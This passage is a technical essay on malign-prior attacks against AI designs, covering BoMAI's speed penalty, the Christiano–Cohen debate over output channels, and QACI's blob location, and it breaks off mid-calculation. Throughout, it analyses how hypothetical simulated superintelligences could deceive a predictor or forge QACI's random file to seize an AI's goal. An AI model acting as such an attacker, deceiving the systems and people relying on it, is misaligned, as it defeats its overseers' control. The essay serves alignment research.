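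The honest program doesn't simulate what happens after the episode until the draw has taken place, so it wastes no steps on wrong guesses. Suppose the draw is a fair coin toss and each wrong guess by the bad program wastes 300 steps. The bad program then needs at least 150 more steps per episode on average than the honest one, a penalty of about 23 bits with β = 0.9. This assumes that the bad program can't avoid the extra work, though Cohen and colleagues give a reasonable argument that it can't.

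### Preparing predictions in advance

In early 2019, Cohen invited comments on a draft of the BoMAI design. The draft penalised the time a program took during each episode, but not the time needed to write the program. Its prior measured a program by the Kolmogorov complexity of its description, so a short piece of code could run for any length of time and output a long, very fast program.

Christiano pointed out that this made the speed penalty almost useless. If an accurate simulation of the room takes at least 10^15 steps per episode and β is below 0.999, the honest hypothesis is penalised by more than 10^12 bits for slowness. A rival hypothesis could compute its predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and store them in a table. The table would be enormous, but its description would be only slightly longer than that of the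 physics, because it would add only the instruction to build a table and the number N. The honest hypothesis would win only if N took about 10^12 bits to describe. Some extremely large numbers have short descriptions, so Christiano estimated that this would happen only after more episodes than any AI could ever go through.

Cohen put the chance that attackers would dominate the draft's prior at about one in five, which he considered high enough to concede the point. He suggested also penalising the preparation time T by a factor of β^(cT), where c is a small constant. How small c can be depends on the size of the table. If each entry takes as long to compute as one episode takes to simulate, a table with fewer than 1/c entries is penalised less than simulating each episode as it comes, and a larger table is penalised more.

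A table covering every possible sequence of actions grows exponentially with the number of episodes, so even a tiny c would make it impractical. Cohen worried that a program might somehow predict what BoMAI would do. Such a program would need only one entry per episode, and c would have to be at least 1/d to stop it from preparing more than d episodes in advance.

Christiano replied by asking whether such a program wouldn't also have to predict everything random in what BoMAI sees, making its running time grow exponentially in its log loss. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. For n fair coin flips it is n bits, and a table that covers every result needs 2^n entries. Christiano thought BoMAI's actions would be much easier to predict than the random observations.

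Christiano also asked what values Cohen had in mind, and Cohen gave 0.9 for β and 1/20 for c. With those values, a program that could predict everything could prepare about 20 episodes before the table became too large to be worthwhile. If an episode contains five coin flips that affect what happens next, the table needs 32 entries for that episode, so preparation is no longer worthwhile. A hundred such flips would require about 10^30 entries.

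The coin flips only help if they affect later observations. If the designer appends a string of flips to the data and nobody uses it again, the attacker can copy the flips from the tape and use the same table whatever the flips turn out to be. But if the operator tosses five coins to decide which of 32 questions to ask, the attacker must either prepare answers to all 32 or wait for the toss and compute the answer during the episode, which incurs the same kind of speed penalty as the honest hypothesis. Under a speed penalty, random data can therefore remove the advantage of preparing in advance, but it doesn't remove an advantage in description length or stop an attacker that computes quickly during the episode.

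Cohen called Christiano's point good news, but added that he didn't like to build anything that would fail if the world were deterministic. His concern is that in a deterministic world with simple laws and a simple starting state, the coin flips follow from information that the honest hypothesis already contains. A program could simulate that world once, in advance, and store one entry per episode. The obstacle would then be gone, and c would again have to be at least 1/d. (Deterministic laws alone would not have this effect. In a many-worlds physics, every result occurs in some branch, and a program still needs n bits to specify the branch in which a given observer saw a given string of n flips.)

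His reluctance is reasonable for a result that is supposed to hold in any computable world, but the amnesia draw also requires that no program can foresee a random result. Cohen and colleagues changed the prior after this exchange. In the May 2019 version, a program's weight depends on the number of states in the machine that runs it, and a large table of stored predictions needs many states. This closes Christiano's loophole more directly than randomness does, because the table's full size lowers its weight even in a deterministic world.

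### Attackers that are also fast

A speed penalty can also favour the attacker. In the same discussion, Wei Dai noted that the fastest known methods for simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer take exponential time. The honest hypothesis might therefore be extremely slow, while a superintelligence in a simpler world could find good shortcuts for predicting a human operator. Its program would be faster than the honest one and might be quite short.

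Cohen answered that the shortcuts themselves would be an even better hypothesis, because a program that simulates aliens who decide to use them, and who later decide when to deceive the victim, must be slower than the shortcuts alone. Dai replied that the simulation could still be the shorter program, because a detailed method for predicting people may take many more bits to write down than a simple world in which somebody discovers it. If β is close to 1, the difference in speed hardly matters and the shorter program ranks higher. Christiano added that the aliens could avoid most of the slowdown if the innermost loop of the prediction method ran directly on the machine.

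A smaller β would penalise the aliens more, but it would also make BoMAI less intelligent. If β is small enough, the most probable hypothesis copies random bits to the output, which is harmless but useless. Cohen proposed starting from a safe value, excluding programs that use fewer than a certain number of steps per episode, and raising that number gradually until the AI reached human level. Dai asked whether any setting would make BoMAI intelligent enough to be useful and still safe, and how anyone could find it when a mistake might be catastrophic. Cohen had no proof that such a setting exists.

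Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently severe speed penalty, BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses. The proof assumes that a program which changes its behaviour after a time has less prior weight than one which behaves the same way throughout. This assumption rules out an attacker that predicts accurately until the critical moment. People who worry about such attackers reject it, so the proof does not settle the matter. They argue that the inhabitants of a simple world can change their behaviour without making the program any longer.

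The guarantee also applies only after some unknown number of episodes. Christiano observed that attackers could cause trouble any finite number of times before then without violating it, since they lose weight only when they predict wrongly. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still has only informal arguments about that early period.

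## The Christiano–Cohen dispute over what an attacker can know

The calculations so far have assumed that the attacker knows where to write. In the running example, its hypothesis uses 80 of its 980 bits to describe two channels, and the inhabitants use them. Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, argues that the inhabitants could not know where their output channel is. He made this case in a 2021 reply to Paul Christiano's 2016 essay on the universal prior (another name for the Solomonoff prior), and the two debated it at length below the reply.

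### How a civilisation would choose its victims

Christiano describes the attack from the attackers' side. A civilisation survives for an extremely long time, spreads through its universe and works out the physics completely. It finds that the physics is very simple in one model of computation, perhaps a Turing machine with 22 states. (A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes and has a fixed set of internal states.) The civilisation has also simulated astronomical numbers of other civilisations, so it knows which models of computation they tend to use when they define a universal prior. Perhaps one in a million uses something like Turing machines. Their prior favours the attackers' universe, so they are the ones worth trying to influence.

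To decide what to write, the attacking civilisation next samples civilisations at random and picks out the data streams on which they run induction. It weights each stream by how much prior probability the victim gives to the attackers' universe, and by how much the attackers would gain from corrupting the prediction. A victim whose language describes the attackers' universe in ten fewer bits counts about a thousand times as much. If the simulations need too much computation to run in full, the attackers have to estimate the result, which Christiano imagines as a scientific project lasting billions of years.

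He argues that this strategy is hard to beat. Averaged over all the important decisions that anyone makes with the prior, no method of predicting the data scores better than the true distribution of those data streams. Attackers who reproduce that distribution should therefore gain weight on average as the data come in, although they may lose weight with any particular victim.

Finally, the civilisation lists the simplest ways a program might read bits out of its universe and writes to as many of these channels as it can, though it never finds out whether this worked. It might encode the stream in the most energetic particle collisions ever produced, in star-sized clumps of matter or in an enormous number of cameras. It ignores channels whose output began long ago and concentrates on those that start late, or that start only after some event it can bring about.

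### A tape that the inhabitants cannot read

Cohen's objection starts from the kind of machine that defines the universal prior. It has an input tape of random bits, some work tapes and an output tape that it can write on but never read. The civilisation lives on the work tapes. Since nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, the inhabitants cannot learn from any experiment what the machine prints. The instructions for printing are also independent of the instructions that run the world. For every machine that prints a 1 in a given situation, there is an equally likely one that prints a 0.

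Cohen thinks the little that attackers could infer would discourage them. Their efforts matter only if their machine still has a high weight after the victim has seen a lot of data. In that case, the machine is probably among the simplest that print those data, so its output must depend on complicated features of their world. If the output came from one simple, isolated spot, a much simpler machine could have printed it. To influence the output, the attackers would have to reshape things that everybody cares about, and a faction of one in a thousand could not do that unnoticed in a remote part of space.

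Christiano replied that this assumes a channel that is already producing output. He meant channels that have not started yet, just as the honest hypothesis produces no output until somebody builds the camera.

### The entropy bound

Cohen also put the objection in terms of information theory. Call the instructions that determine what a program prints its output rule. The inhabitants know that rule i has probability p_i, but they cannot find out which rule is the real one. They choose at random, and act as if rule i were the real one with probability q_i. However intelligent they are,

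Σ p_i log₂ q_i ≤ Σ p_i log₂ p_i, summed over all rules i.

The right-hand side is minus the entropy of the rule, so on average the attackers lose at least as many bits by guessing as the rule has entropy.

If four rules, A, B, C and D, are equally likely and each reads a different place, the entropy is 2 bits. Inhabitants who pick a place at random are right with probability 1/4 whichever rule is real, so they lose 2 bits. If they favour A with probability 1/2 and give the others 1/6 each, they lose 1 bit when A is real and about 2.6 bits otherwise, or 2.2 bits on average. Cohen's example was a machine with ten states, two work tapes and an input tape. It can be in 80 different situations, and in each it may print a 0, a 1 or nothing, which gives 3^80 possible rules, or about 127 bits of entropy.

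### What the bound leaves out

Christiano accepted the inequality but did not see how it protects the victim. He pointed out that the prior contains programs with all four rules, and that each program runs the same world with the same inhabitants. If the inhabitants write at A, the programs with rule A print their message, and these have a quarter of the total weight. The loss is the 2 bits that Cohen calculated, but specifying rule A also takes 2 bits, and the length of the attacker hypothesis already includes them. In the running example, the 80 bits for the channels already cover the loss from not knowing the rule.

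The inhabitants can also do better than guess. If rules C and D read places that nobody can influence, the inhabitants can ignore them and write in the places that A and B read. This gives them half the total weight, a loss of 1 bit. That loss is less than the entropy, but it does not contradict the inequality, which applies to an agent that must pick a single rule. Christiano expected most output rules to be uncontrollable, and he expected the attackers to cover many of the rest at once.

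Christiano's main reply was a version of the bridge-rule argument, that a camera on Earth is itself an unlikely place for a program to read from. None of Cohen's 3^80 rules reads a camera, because a rule that did would need many more states. For illustration, he supposed that one in 2^1000 of the ways to read bits out of a given physics picks out a particular camera, and that one in 2^600 picks out the highest-energy events in the universe. The attackers' chance of being read is then tiny, but it is still 2^400 times the camera's, an advantage of 400 bits.

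If the physics were the Game of Life, for example, attackers could put the data into a single cell over consecutive steps, though this would take enormous effort. A program could then read the data far more easily than from a hard drive. Cohen agreed that some output rules need fewer extra states than others.

The figures of 1,000 and 600 bits are invented, and Christiano himself raised a point for the other side. The camera comes earlier in history, when less is going on, so a rule such as "find some interesting structure and read from it" would find it more easily. He thought the effect was small, but even a small effect could matter in the running example, where the attacker stays ahead only while its channels take fewer than 100 bits. If they took 127 bits, as in Cohen's ten-state machine, the attacker would be 27 bits behind.

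Cohen then suggested that all the inhabitants' actions are equally good in a simpler case, where they want the next bit to be a 1 and every output rule has an equally likely mirror image that swaps 0 and 1. Christiano disagreed because they want a 1 that follows the victim's data. Suppose the victim has seen 0110. The attackers send 01101, using photons of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round prints 10010, which is wrong from the first bit, so the victim discards it. A wrong guess about the code can therefore never push the victim in the wrong direction. The symmetry halves the attackers' weight, but it also halves the weight of the honest hypothesis.

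I think this answers the symmetry argument, provided the attackers know the victim's data. Cohen later withdrew part of his claim. He agreed that the inhabitants could make a particular 1,000-bit string more likely to appear in the output by writing it somewhere in their world, because the output is probably simple to describe given the world. He still thought this would give them very little precise control.

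### Acting with a probability of 1 percent

A civilisation would also have to choose to carry out the attack. Christiano suggested that it could use fewer resources by acting with a probability of only 1 percent and otherwise ignoring the matter. This lowers the attack's weight by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits.

Cohen objected that randomising reduces the attack's benefit along with what the attacker gives up to carry it out. If a pair of shoes is not worth $100 to somebody, a 1 percent chance of buying them is not worth an expected $1 either. Christiano replied that influence is not proportional to weight. Attackers with 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis have 99.9 percent of the total weight. If they halve their chance of acting, they still have 99.8 percent. In the running example, acting with a probability of 1 percent would reduce the lead from 20 bits to about 13, or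 10,000 to 1, which would hardly change the attackers' influence on the victim. The reply fails if rival attackers compete for the same victim, because an attacker that loses weight then loses influence to its rivals.

A different doubt about motive may be more serious. In Christiano's version, nobody runs these programs and the victim only reasons about what they would print, so the inhabitants have a reason to act only if the victim's reasoning reflects what they do. Christiano said that the whole argument fails if no civilisation acts on such a connection, and he expected many people to disagree with him mainly on this point. The connection would be stronger if the victim simulated the early history of civilisations to see which commit to the attack.

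### A program without the civilisation

Cohen also proposed a program that would compete with the attackers. Their advantage comes from concentrating on data that matter to somebody's decisions, and the program would do this directly. It would sample from the universal prior, keep only the strings that important decision-makers use, and print one of those. It would contain no agent waiting for a chance to deceive anyone. Christiano doubted that such a program would be short, because describing the prior within itself takes many bits. Cohen thought the civilisation would face the same overhead, and he gave rough estimates of both lengths.

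| What the program has to specify | Plausible range (bits) | Best guess (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation emerges | 10–50 | 18 |
| The program has not printed anything yet | 10–30 | 18 |
| The civilisation guesses a channel it can control | 18–150 | 40 |
| It decides to write out important victims' data | 8–35 | 15 |
| It decides to deceive them later | 1–12 | 5 |
| **Attackers, total** | | **96** |
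| **Direct program** | 18–100 | **30** |

On these figures the harmless program is 66 bits shorter. Christiano thought 20 bits was too many for the two decisions together, since it means that only about one civilisation in a million attempts the attack. He called that rate surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also proposed a shortcut for the attackers, a program that searches many worlds for the kind of signal civilisations might build for this purpose. It would replace the first three steps and perhaps most of the fourth.

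Cohen tentatively thought that searching for signals would take about as many bits as searching for important data, to within 8 to 15 bits. If searching for signals takes 15 fewer bits and the fourth step takes none, the attackers need 20 bits, 10 fewer than the direct program. If they still need bits for the fourth step, the total is 35, 5 more than the direct program. The outcome therefore depends on differences much smaller than the uncertainty in Cohen's guesses, and the exchange ended without agreement.

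### Unknown data and unknown channels

The phrase "the attacker cannot know" can refer to the victim's data, which determine what the attacker has to write, or to the output channel, which determines where to write it. Cohen's entropy bound concerns the channel, while anchor data affect only what the attacker has to write.

Christiano thought that choosing what to write would take few bits, only log₂ N for N targets. In an earlier discussion he suggested, as an example, that one string in a quadrillion might be worth the trouble, which would save the attackers about 50 bits. Cohen answered that they cannot save more by shortening their list of targets. If they drop 99 percent of the important victims, each remaining victim faces attackers who are 7 bits stronger, but any given victim is probably no longer on the list. If different attackers choose different victims, only 1 percent of them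 choose any given victim, which cancels the 7-bit gain.

Adding coin flips to the data leaves the attackers' lead unchanged, as calculated earlier. The flips don't affect the channel either, because it depends on the attackers' physics and on the language that defines the victim's prior. Cohen's argument therefore doesn't support unguessable anchors, since the victim is safe without one if he is right about the channel. If Christiano is right, the attackers keep their advantage even when fair coin flips are added.

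A designer has some influence over how the channels compare. They could hide the choice of language, as Xu considered, which would make it harder for attackers to tell which channels are simple. They could also make the honest channel easier to describe. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, David Matolcsi quotes a friend's remark that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have been a great benefit to our souls, since it made everyone nearby easier to point to. Matolcsi mentions this to show how odd it is to weight places by description length. Under that weighting, data stored beside such an object would have a shorter bridge rule, but the attackers can also build landmarks, probably larger ones.

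### Other versions of the attack

Other discussions make some of the attackers' difficulties with the channel look smaller. One is an essay Vlad Mikulik wrote before Cohen's reply, indexed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*. A commenter on the essay worried that a program would need a huge number of bits to specify a starting time late enough for a civilisation to have studied the prior. The commenter then suggested that the program could wait until a short pattern that rarely occurs naturally appears at a certain place, and start reading there, so the inhabitants could take as long as they liked. Mikulik added that the honest hypothesis has to specify a starting time as well. If so, that requirement partly offsets Cohen's 18 bits for a program that has not printed anything yet.

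Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* credits Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, with observing that it may take too many bits to point to very late times in the attackers' world. A trigger pattern might avoid this problem, but the attackers would have to guess the pattern. Wyeth himself changed his mind about the victim's data. He had thought that the attackers' hypothesis must specify the victim's planet just as the honest one does, but he now accepts that the attackers get most of this information without extra bits by considering only decision-makers.

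One of Wyeth's commenters suggests that the attackers might live in the future of the victim's own world and reuse the records of what the predictor saw. This would be worse for anchor data, because they could look up the coin flips instead of guessing them. Like the honest hypothesis, theirs would still need the bits that specify how the flips landed, and it would also need a channel at a later date.

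Attackers without such records have to compute what the victim will see. nostalgebraist doubts that they could do this fast enough. A reply to his *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* agrees that attackers need a more efficient method than the victim's predictor, but points out that most problems can be solved by algorithms of very different speeds. A faster algorithm would not help with fair coin flips, since no algorithm can predict them.

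Matolcsi's version makes both kinds of ignorance less important. His attackers run many simulations of the victim, so that it concludes it is probably in one of them and expects the rewards the attackers would give. They do not have to send a message through an unknown channel, because they control everything the simulated victim observes, and they do not have to guess an anchor, because the simulated victim tosses its own coins. In an infinite universe, simply counting copies does not work, so Matolcsi weights each simulation by how easily a program could point to it. Describing a place in the attackers' world then matters again, but the attackers can choose a simple place for the simulation without knowing what any output tape records.

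## QACI: finding our world by a random file

The coin flips considered so far gave a predictor extra data and left the attacker's lead unchanged. QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval, pronounced "quashy") instead uses random data to tie an AI's goal to one person at one moment in our world. Tamsin Leake developed the proposal in 2023 at Orthogonal, a non-profit research organisation.

### What the person would have answered

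Leake explains the plan in a dialogue between characters from the anime series Evangelion. A computer generates a random file several gigabytes long, and a person immediately reads it. If the file looks random, nothing else happens. If it held a question, the person would think about it for perhaps a week and then save an answer in a second file. In reality the file is noise and nobody answers anything, but the AI's goal depends on the answers the person would have given.

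The AI runs later, returns a single action, such as a command for a Linux computer, and halts. Leake expects the command to build and start a better AI. The AI looks for the action that scores highest on a particular mathematical function. Roughly, the function starts with our world just after the file appeared and replaces the file with a request for a good way to score actions, padded with zeros to the full length. It then lets the world run on, finds the answer file, and interprets its contents as a formula that gives every action a score between 0 and 1. No computer could work this out exactly, but Leake expects a capable AI to make good guesses, much as people guess what a friend is thinking without simulating the universe from the Big Bang.

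A week is too short to decide what a powerful AI should do, so an answer may contain further calls to QACI. The person can write, in effect, "put these notes in the file and use whatever I answer then". Many imagined versions of the same person, each with a week, can pass notes through a chain or a large network. If one fails to answer, perhaps because of an accident, the others can carry on. The AI can't ask a manipulative question, because the designers choose the first question and the person chooses the rest. It also can't influence the person, because the person's week ends before the AI starts.

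Leake took part of the idea from PreDCA, a proposal from Kosoy's research programme in which the AI searches the universe for the agent that caused it to exist and adopts that agent's goals. PreDCA needs criteria to tell the intended user from a nearby fly or from the process of evolution. Leake wanted a target for which information theory could give guarantees, and chose bitstrings. Orthogonal similarly argues that an AI built to maximise diamonds would need a definition of "diamond" that survives changes in our understanding of physics, whereas QACI only has to identify a file causally connected to a person.

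### Why the file is random and large

A goal that refers to "the person who read this file" could pick out someone in any world that contains the file. Leake therefore asks for a very large piece of data that is "unlikely to be replicated outside of this world".

A file of a billion zeros would be useless for finding our world. Blank disks and empty stretches of space would match it in almost any world, and a short program could generate the file instead of finding it in one. A program that generates a particular file of a billion random bits would almost certainly have to be about a billion bits long.

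A much smaller file would be rare enough, since the chance that 1,000 given random bits appear at a given place is about 1 in 10^301. But the file also has to be long enough to hold text, because the question that replaces it and the answer must both be exactly the same length as the file. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, reserve 2^31 bits of each answer, about 268 megabytes, for a tag that marks it as genuine. If that tag proved too short, they would conclude that the scheme had a fundamental flaw that no manageable size could fix.

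### Blob location

Leake calls a file used in this way a blob. A world-state is a complete description of a world at one moment, such as the list of live cells in the Game of Life. To locate a blob in a world-state, one could start with every program that returns the blob when given that world-state, and weight each program by its simplicity. The sum of the weights then measures how easy the blob is to find.

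QACI also has to replace the blob, so it uses pairs of programs. The first program, f, splits a world-state into the blob and a second bitstring, τ (tau), which records everything else. The second, g, builds a world-state from a blob and τ. Given the original blob, g should return the original world. Given a question of the same length, it should return a world that differs only in the file's contents. A blob location is the function γ (gamma) that takes any blob and returns the world-state g builds from it with the same τ.

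Leake and Persson give each blob location the weight

Loc(γ) = Σ K(f, g; ξ) × δ(ω) × 2^(−n) × S(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (R(g, (b′, τ)) + R(f, g(b′, τ))),

summed over all f, g, ω, τ and b′ that meet three conditions:

- f(ω) = (b, τ), and no world-state in which f finds b has a higher δ than ω.
- f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ) for every n-bit string b″.
- γ(b″) = g(b″, τ) for every n-bit string b″.

| Symbol | Meaning |
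|---|---|
| b, n | the real blob and its length in bits |
| ω | a world-state that contains the blob |
| δ(ω) | the weight of that world-state within its universe |
| f, g | the program that splits a world-state and the program that reassembles one |
| τ | everything in the world-state except the blob |
| b′ | a substitute blob; the factor 2^(−n) averages over all of them |
| ξ (xi) | information that the searches for different blobs can share |
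| K | the simplicity of the pair of programs, given ξ |
| S | how much of their past two world-states have in common |
| R | the running time of a program on a given input, in steps |

The factor K serves as the simplicity prior. In Leake and Persson's suggested version, a program of ℓ bits that produces an object after t steps contributes 1/(2^ℓ × (t + 1))² to the object's weight. Each extra bit divides the weight by 4 instead of 2, as in Schmidhuber's speed prior. Their sketch applies the same penalty to the starting state of a world, so the attacker's lead doubles here too.

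K also counts information only once if f and g both use it. The shared information ξ does the same for all the blobs that QACI has to find. For example, ξ might describe how to read a certain laptop's memory out of the laws of physics, so that each search adds only a date and a range of memory addresses. That description is most of the bridge rule. It is counted once for the honest hypothesis instead of several times, but an attacker with a simple output channel can still avoid most of it.

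The weight δ depends on how long a world takes to reach a state and, in a quantum world, on the branch weight, which is the measure that many-worlds physics gives to one outcome of quantum events. The time penalty is mild, since a state that takes a thousand times as many steps to reach loses only about 20 bits. The condition that no other match may have a higher δ is meant to favour the earliest copy of the file over later copies.

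Dividing by the running times penalises far-fetched readings, such as a program that does an enormous calculation to turn the positions of the atoms in a rock into the file. The remainder τ can be any size without penalty.

S is a sum over all possible earlier states v:

S(ω, ω′) = Σ U(start, v) × U(v, ω) × U(v, ω′).

Here U(v, ω) is the degree to which ω lies in the future of v. A pair of world-states that diverged recently should score higher than a pair with little shared history.

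### A world with eight cells

A toy world, which is not Leake's, shows what each part of the formula does. It has eight cells. Its laws always set the first four to 1010 and fill the last four, which are the file, by tossing fair coins. This time the coins gave 0110, so the world-state is 1010 0110. There are 16 possible results, each with a δ of 1/16. The only earlier state is the one before the toss, so S is 1/16 × 1/16, or 2^-8, for any two results. S is 0 if the laws can't produce one of the two states. Every program takes 8 steps, so the running times always contribute a factor of 1/16.

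The honest f returns the last four cells as the blob and the first four as τ, and the honest g puts them back together. If we substitute 1111 for the blob, g builds 1010 1111, and f splits this into the blob 1111 and the τ 1010, as the second condition requires. The other substitutes work the same way. If the pair is 10 bits long, K is 2^-20 and the total weight is 2^-20 × 2^-4 × 2^-8 × 2^-4 = 2^-36.

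For a pair of f and g to get any weight, f has to read something that g can write. A rival f that returned 0110 whatever the cells contain would find the file in every world, but it would still return 0110 when g tried to insert 1111. The pair would fail for 15 of the 16 strings and get no weight.

Passing the test does not guarantee that the rest of the world stays the same. Another f could read the last four cells and leave τ empty, while g always sets the first four cells to 0000. This pair returns every substitute correctly but replaces everything outside the file, including anybody who might have answered. Leake introduced S because the test alone constrains g and τ so little. In the toy world, the laws never produce a state that begins with 0000, so S is 0 for this pair.

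A more elaborate rival builds the file into its programs as a mask, which is a list of bits to flip. It reads the first four cells, 1010, and flips the first two to get 0110. To insert a substitute, its g flips the same two bits before writing. This works for every string, although the file was never in those cells. The mask makes the pair 4 bits longer, which lowers K to 2^-28. The pair matches all 16 results of the coin toss, so its total δ is 1. But the laws allow only the one substitute in 16 that leaves the first four cells at 1010. The total weight is 2^-44, which is 1/256 of the honest location's.

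The same trick works better in a world with no coins, where all eight cells are always 0. The programs read the last four cells and use the mask 0110.

| Pair of programs | K | Total δ | Average S | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: reads the file | 2^-20 | 2^-4 | 2^-8 | 2^-36 |
| Returns a constant | fails the test | | | 0 |
| Discards the rest of the world | 2^-20 | 2^-4 | 0 | 0 |
| Masks the fixed cells | 2^-28 | 1 | 2^-12 | 2^-44 |
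| Masks blank cells in a world without coins | 2^-28 | 1 | 2^-4 | 2^-36 |

The last pair has the same weight as the honest one. With n coin flips, the honest location loses n bits through δ, because the coins had to land that way. It loses another 2n bits through S, which counts the improbability of both the real file and the substitute. The masked location in the coinless world loses 2n bits for its mask and n bits because only one substitute gives a possible state. Each loses 3n bits, so a longer random file doesn't help against this rival. The outcome depends on which world and which programs are simpler, and an empty world is much simpler than ours.

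If the coins had landed 0000, the coinless world would need no mask, and its weight would rise to 2^-28, which is 256 times the honest location's. If the file is random, the rival must at least contain a full copy of it.

QACI also locates reference files, such as a copy of Wikipedia, to help it identify our world. The dialogue considers letting ξ draw on the files' contents, but Leake rejects this because the programs meant to find the files could then return them as constants. The substitution test would rule out a plain constant, but a mask taken from ξ would pass the test and add almost no complexity, so the prohibition is still necessary.

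### Substitute files in other branches

In the toy world, the coins could have produced any string that replaces the file. Leake makes the same point about QACI. If the file comes from quantum events, inserting a different string may just mean finding another branch of a many-worlds physics, in which those events turned out differently. That branch need not break any law of physics. The person, the room and the computer are the same until the measurement, which happens to produce a question instead of the usual noise.

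A file with a deterministic origin has no such nearby alternatives. The AI's own code, for example, results from its programmers' decisions. For the code to be different, either something impossible must happen on the disk or the programmers must have a different history, in which case they may not be quite the same people. Using a quantum-random file therefore makes the question "what would this person have answered?" much better defined, although it does not change an attacker's weight.

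One remaining difficulty is that a file leaves traces as soon as it exists, for example in the computer's working memory. If τ contains those traces, g builds a world in which the file and its traces don't match, and no branch looks like that. The programs would have to treat the traces as part of the blob, or find the file before it has left any.

The published definition of S also falls short of its purpose. Leake and Persson calculate U(v, ω) from the weight of v at one time and the weight of ω at a later time, with both times counted from the start of the universe. The calculation does not require ω to have developed out of v, so two branches that separated billions of years ago can score as well as two that separated at the measurement. A later version could correct this, and Leake says in the dialogue that this part of the mathematics needs attention from somebody who knows more physics.

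### Finding the wrong file

Leake distinguishes two kinds of mislocation. A naive mislocation is an accident, such as a chance copy of the file in random matter (a "Boltzmann blob") or the masked cells in the toy world. An adversarial mislocation is caused by an agent that has made its own copy easy to find. This is QACI's version of the acausal prediction attack.

Naive mislocations may do little harm, because an action's final score is a weighted average over all locations. Suppose the honest location has 10 percent of the weight and gives one action a score of 1 and another a score of 0. Let 1,000 accidental locations share the other 90 percent and score both actions at random. The honest location contributes 0.1 to the difference between the final scores, while the random scores typically shift it by about 0.01 in either direction, so the action favoured by the honest location still scores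 higher. The averaging is less reassuring when an AI searches an enormous number of actions, since a few of them will get high random scores by luck.

How QACI handles answers also affects the amount of noise. It ignores any answer that doesn't parse as a formula of the right type, which should remove most garbled results. It then rescales the answers at each location so that their weights add up to 1. Leake and Persson do this so that an honest location doesn't lose weight if its answer is hard to find, for example after a long chain of questions. Unfortunately, if a location has nobody to answer and a valid formula appears there only by an absurd coincidence, that formula also gets the location's full weight. Rescaling also means that the question file and the reference files almost entirely determine which world counts.

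Averaging does not protect against an adversary. If a single attacker held the 90 percent and scored the two actions the other way round, its preferred action would win by 0.9 to 0.1. Leake expects most such attackers to be unfriendly superintelligences, either alien or built on Earth, including AIs that QACI itself might produce. An attacker on Earth could fill its part of the universe with fake questions and answers, so QACI prefers the earliest match, requires the files to appear in a certain order, and signs the answers.

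These measures do little against an attacker in another world. Leake hopes that the people inside QACI will come up with a decision theory that makes such attackers harmless, and that a method of bargaining between scoring functions will limit what threats can achieve. The dialogue leaves open whether an attacker could use many-worlds physics to produce every possible file, and what to do if somebody launches an unaligned superintelligence during the imagined week. Such a launch would corrupt the answers even if QACI had found the right file.

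### QACI since 2023

Orthogonal launched on 19 April 2023, according to LessWrong's *Organization Updates*. In the announcement, Orthogonal called QACI its main agenda and expected significant progress within months to years. Leake, its co-founder and head of research, published the dialogue and the formal version with Persson that year. According to the dialogue, Leake had never done serious mathematics before QACI and took on the formalisation because almost nobody else would.

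A year later QACI was still active but small. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists two names, Leake and Persson, $55,000 of publicly announced funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and one output for the year. It lists critiques as "none found", probably because few people had worked through the mathematics. The theory section of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has no entry for QACI, although it covers related work such as Kosoy's.

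Leake also mentioned plans for a "QACI 2", which would identify the person as whatever interacts with the AI's computer, without needing a random file. The posts at the top of the list under Leake's username, carado, don't include such a version.

The one output from 2024, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, changes the prior instead of the anchor. In it, Leake calls malign hypotheses in the prior a crux for the whole task of designing an AI's goal, whatever the AI is trying to locate or model. The post describes a chatbot that learns who its user is from their conversation, so the chat history replaces the file. Leake proposes that the chatbot's hypotheses describe the user's beliefs instead of being programs that could have produced the user's words. Leake hopes that an impostor would then need a much stranger and more complex set of beliefs than a person who has been sincere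 all along.

This works only if malice makes a hypothesis more complex, which isn't true of programs that simulate worlds. It might be true of sets of beliefs, if no agent can develop inside them. But Leake also wants the beliefs to be roughly consistent, and notes that a set of inference rules weighted by simplicity may amount to a simplicity prior over programs. Leake calls the post's formulas mostly "pseudomath" and leaves the problem open.

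## Forging the random file by producing every possible file

QACI's random file is far too long to guess, but an attacker may be able to forge it by producing every possible file. At the end of the dialogue, Leake worries that hostile alien AIs could capture blob locations by "bruteforcing blob generation using many-worlds", and asks someone who understands physics better to work out whether they could forge any possible file. The calculations below, which are not Leake's, suggest that they could, and that a longer file would not stop them.

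In *QACI: the problem of blob location*, a post that predates the dialogue, Leake expects remote aliens to arrange their part of the universe to collect as much location weight as possible. The defence in that post relies on order in time, which does little against a civilisation in another universe, since it can put its fakes in any order.

### A copy in some branch

In a many-worlds physics, a quantum measurement with two equally likely results produces two branches, each with half the original branch weight. Suppose an attacker makes n such measurements and stores the results in a field that a short program can find. Every possible n-bit file then appears in that field in some branch, with a weight of 2^-n. The attacker can do this without knowing anything about the anchor, using only n bits of storage.

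Without branches, it would have to write the files side by side. If it used one atom per file and had 10^80 atoms, roughly the number in the observable universe, it could cover every possible file of 265 bits, but QACI's file has tens of billions of bits.

The attacker must also supply an answer, and it can put the same formula in every branch, one that gives high scores to the actions the attacker wants. Blob location finds the branch in which the field holds the real file, then replaces the file with the question. This amounts to moving to the branch where the measurements produced the question, and that branch also contains the attacker's answer.

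Two of Leake's choices make this forgery easy. First, worlds in the prior run on a quantum version of a universal computer, because an ordinary one might take exponentially long to simulate a universe like ours. Any attacker's world can therefore contain quantum coins. Second, QACI relies on quantum branches to insert its own question, so a designer who ruled out worlds that produce every possible file would also rule out ours.

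### The ratio of weights

The honest file comes from the same kind of measurement as the forgery. Only a 2^-n share of our universe's branch weight has this particular file on this computer.

Let W_H and W_A be the weights of the honest and the attacker's location before the random bits come in. If the formula multiplies a location by its branch weight, the odds of attacker against honest are

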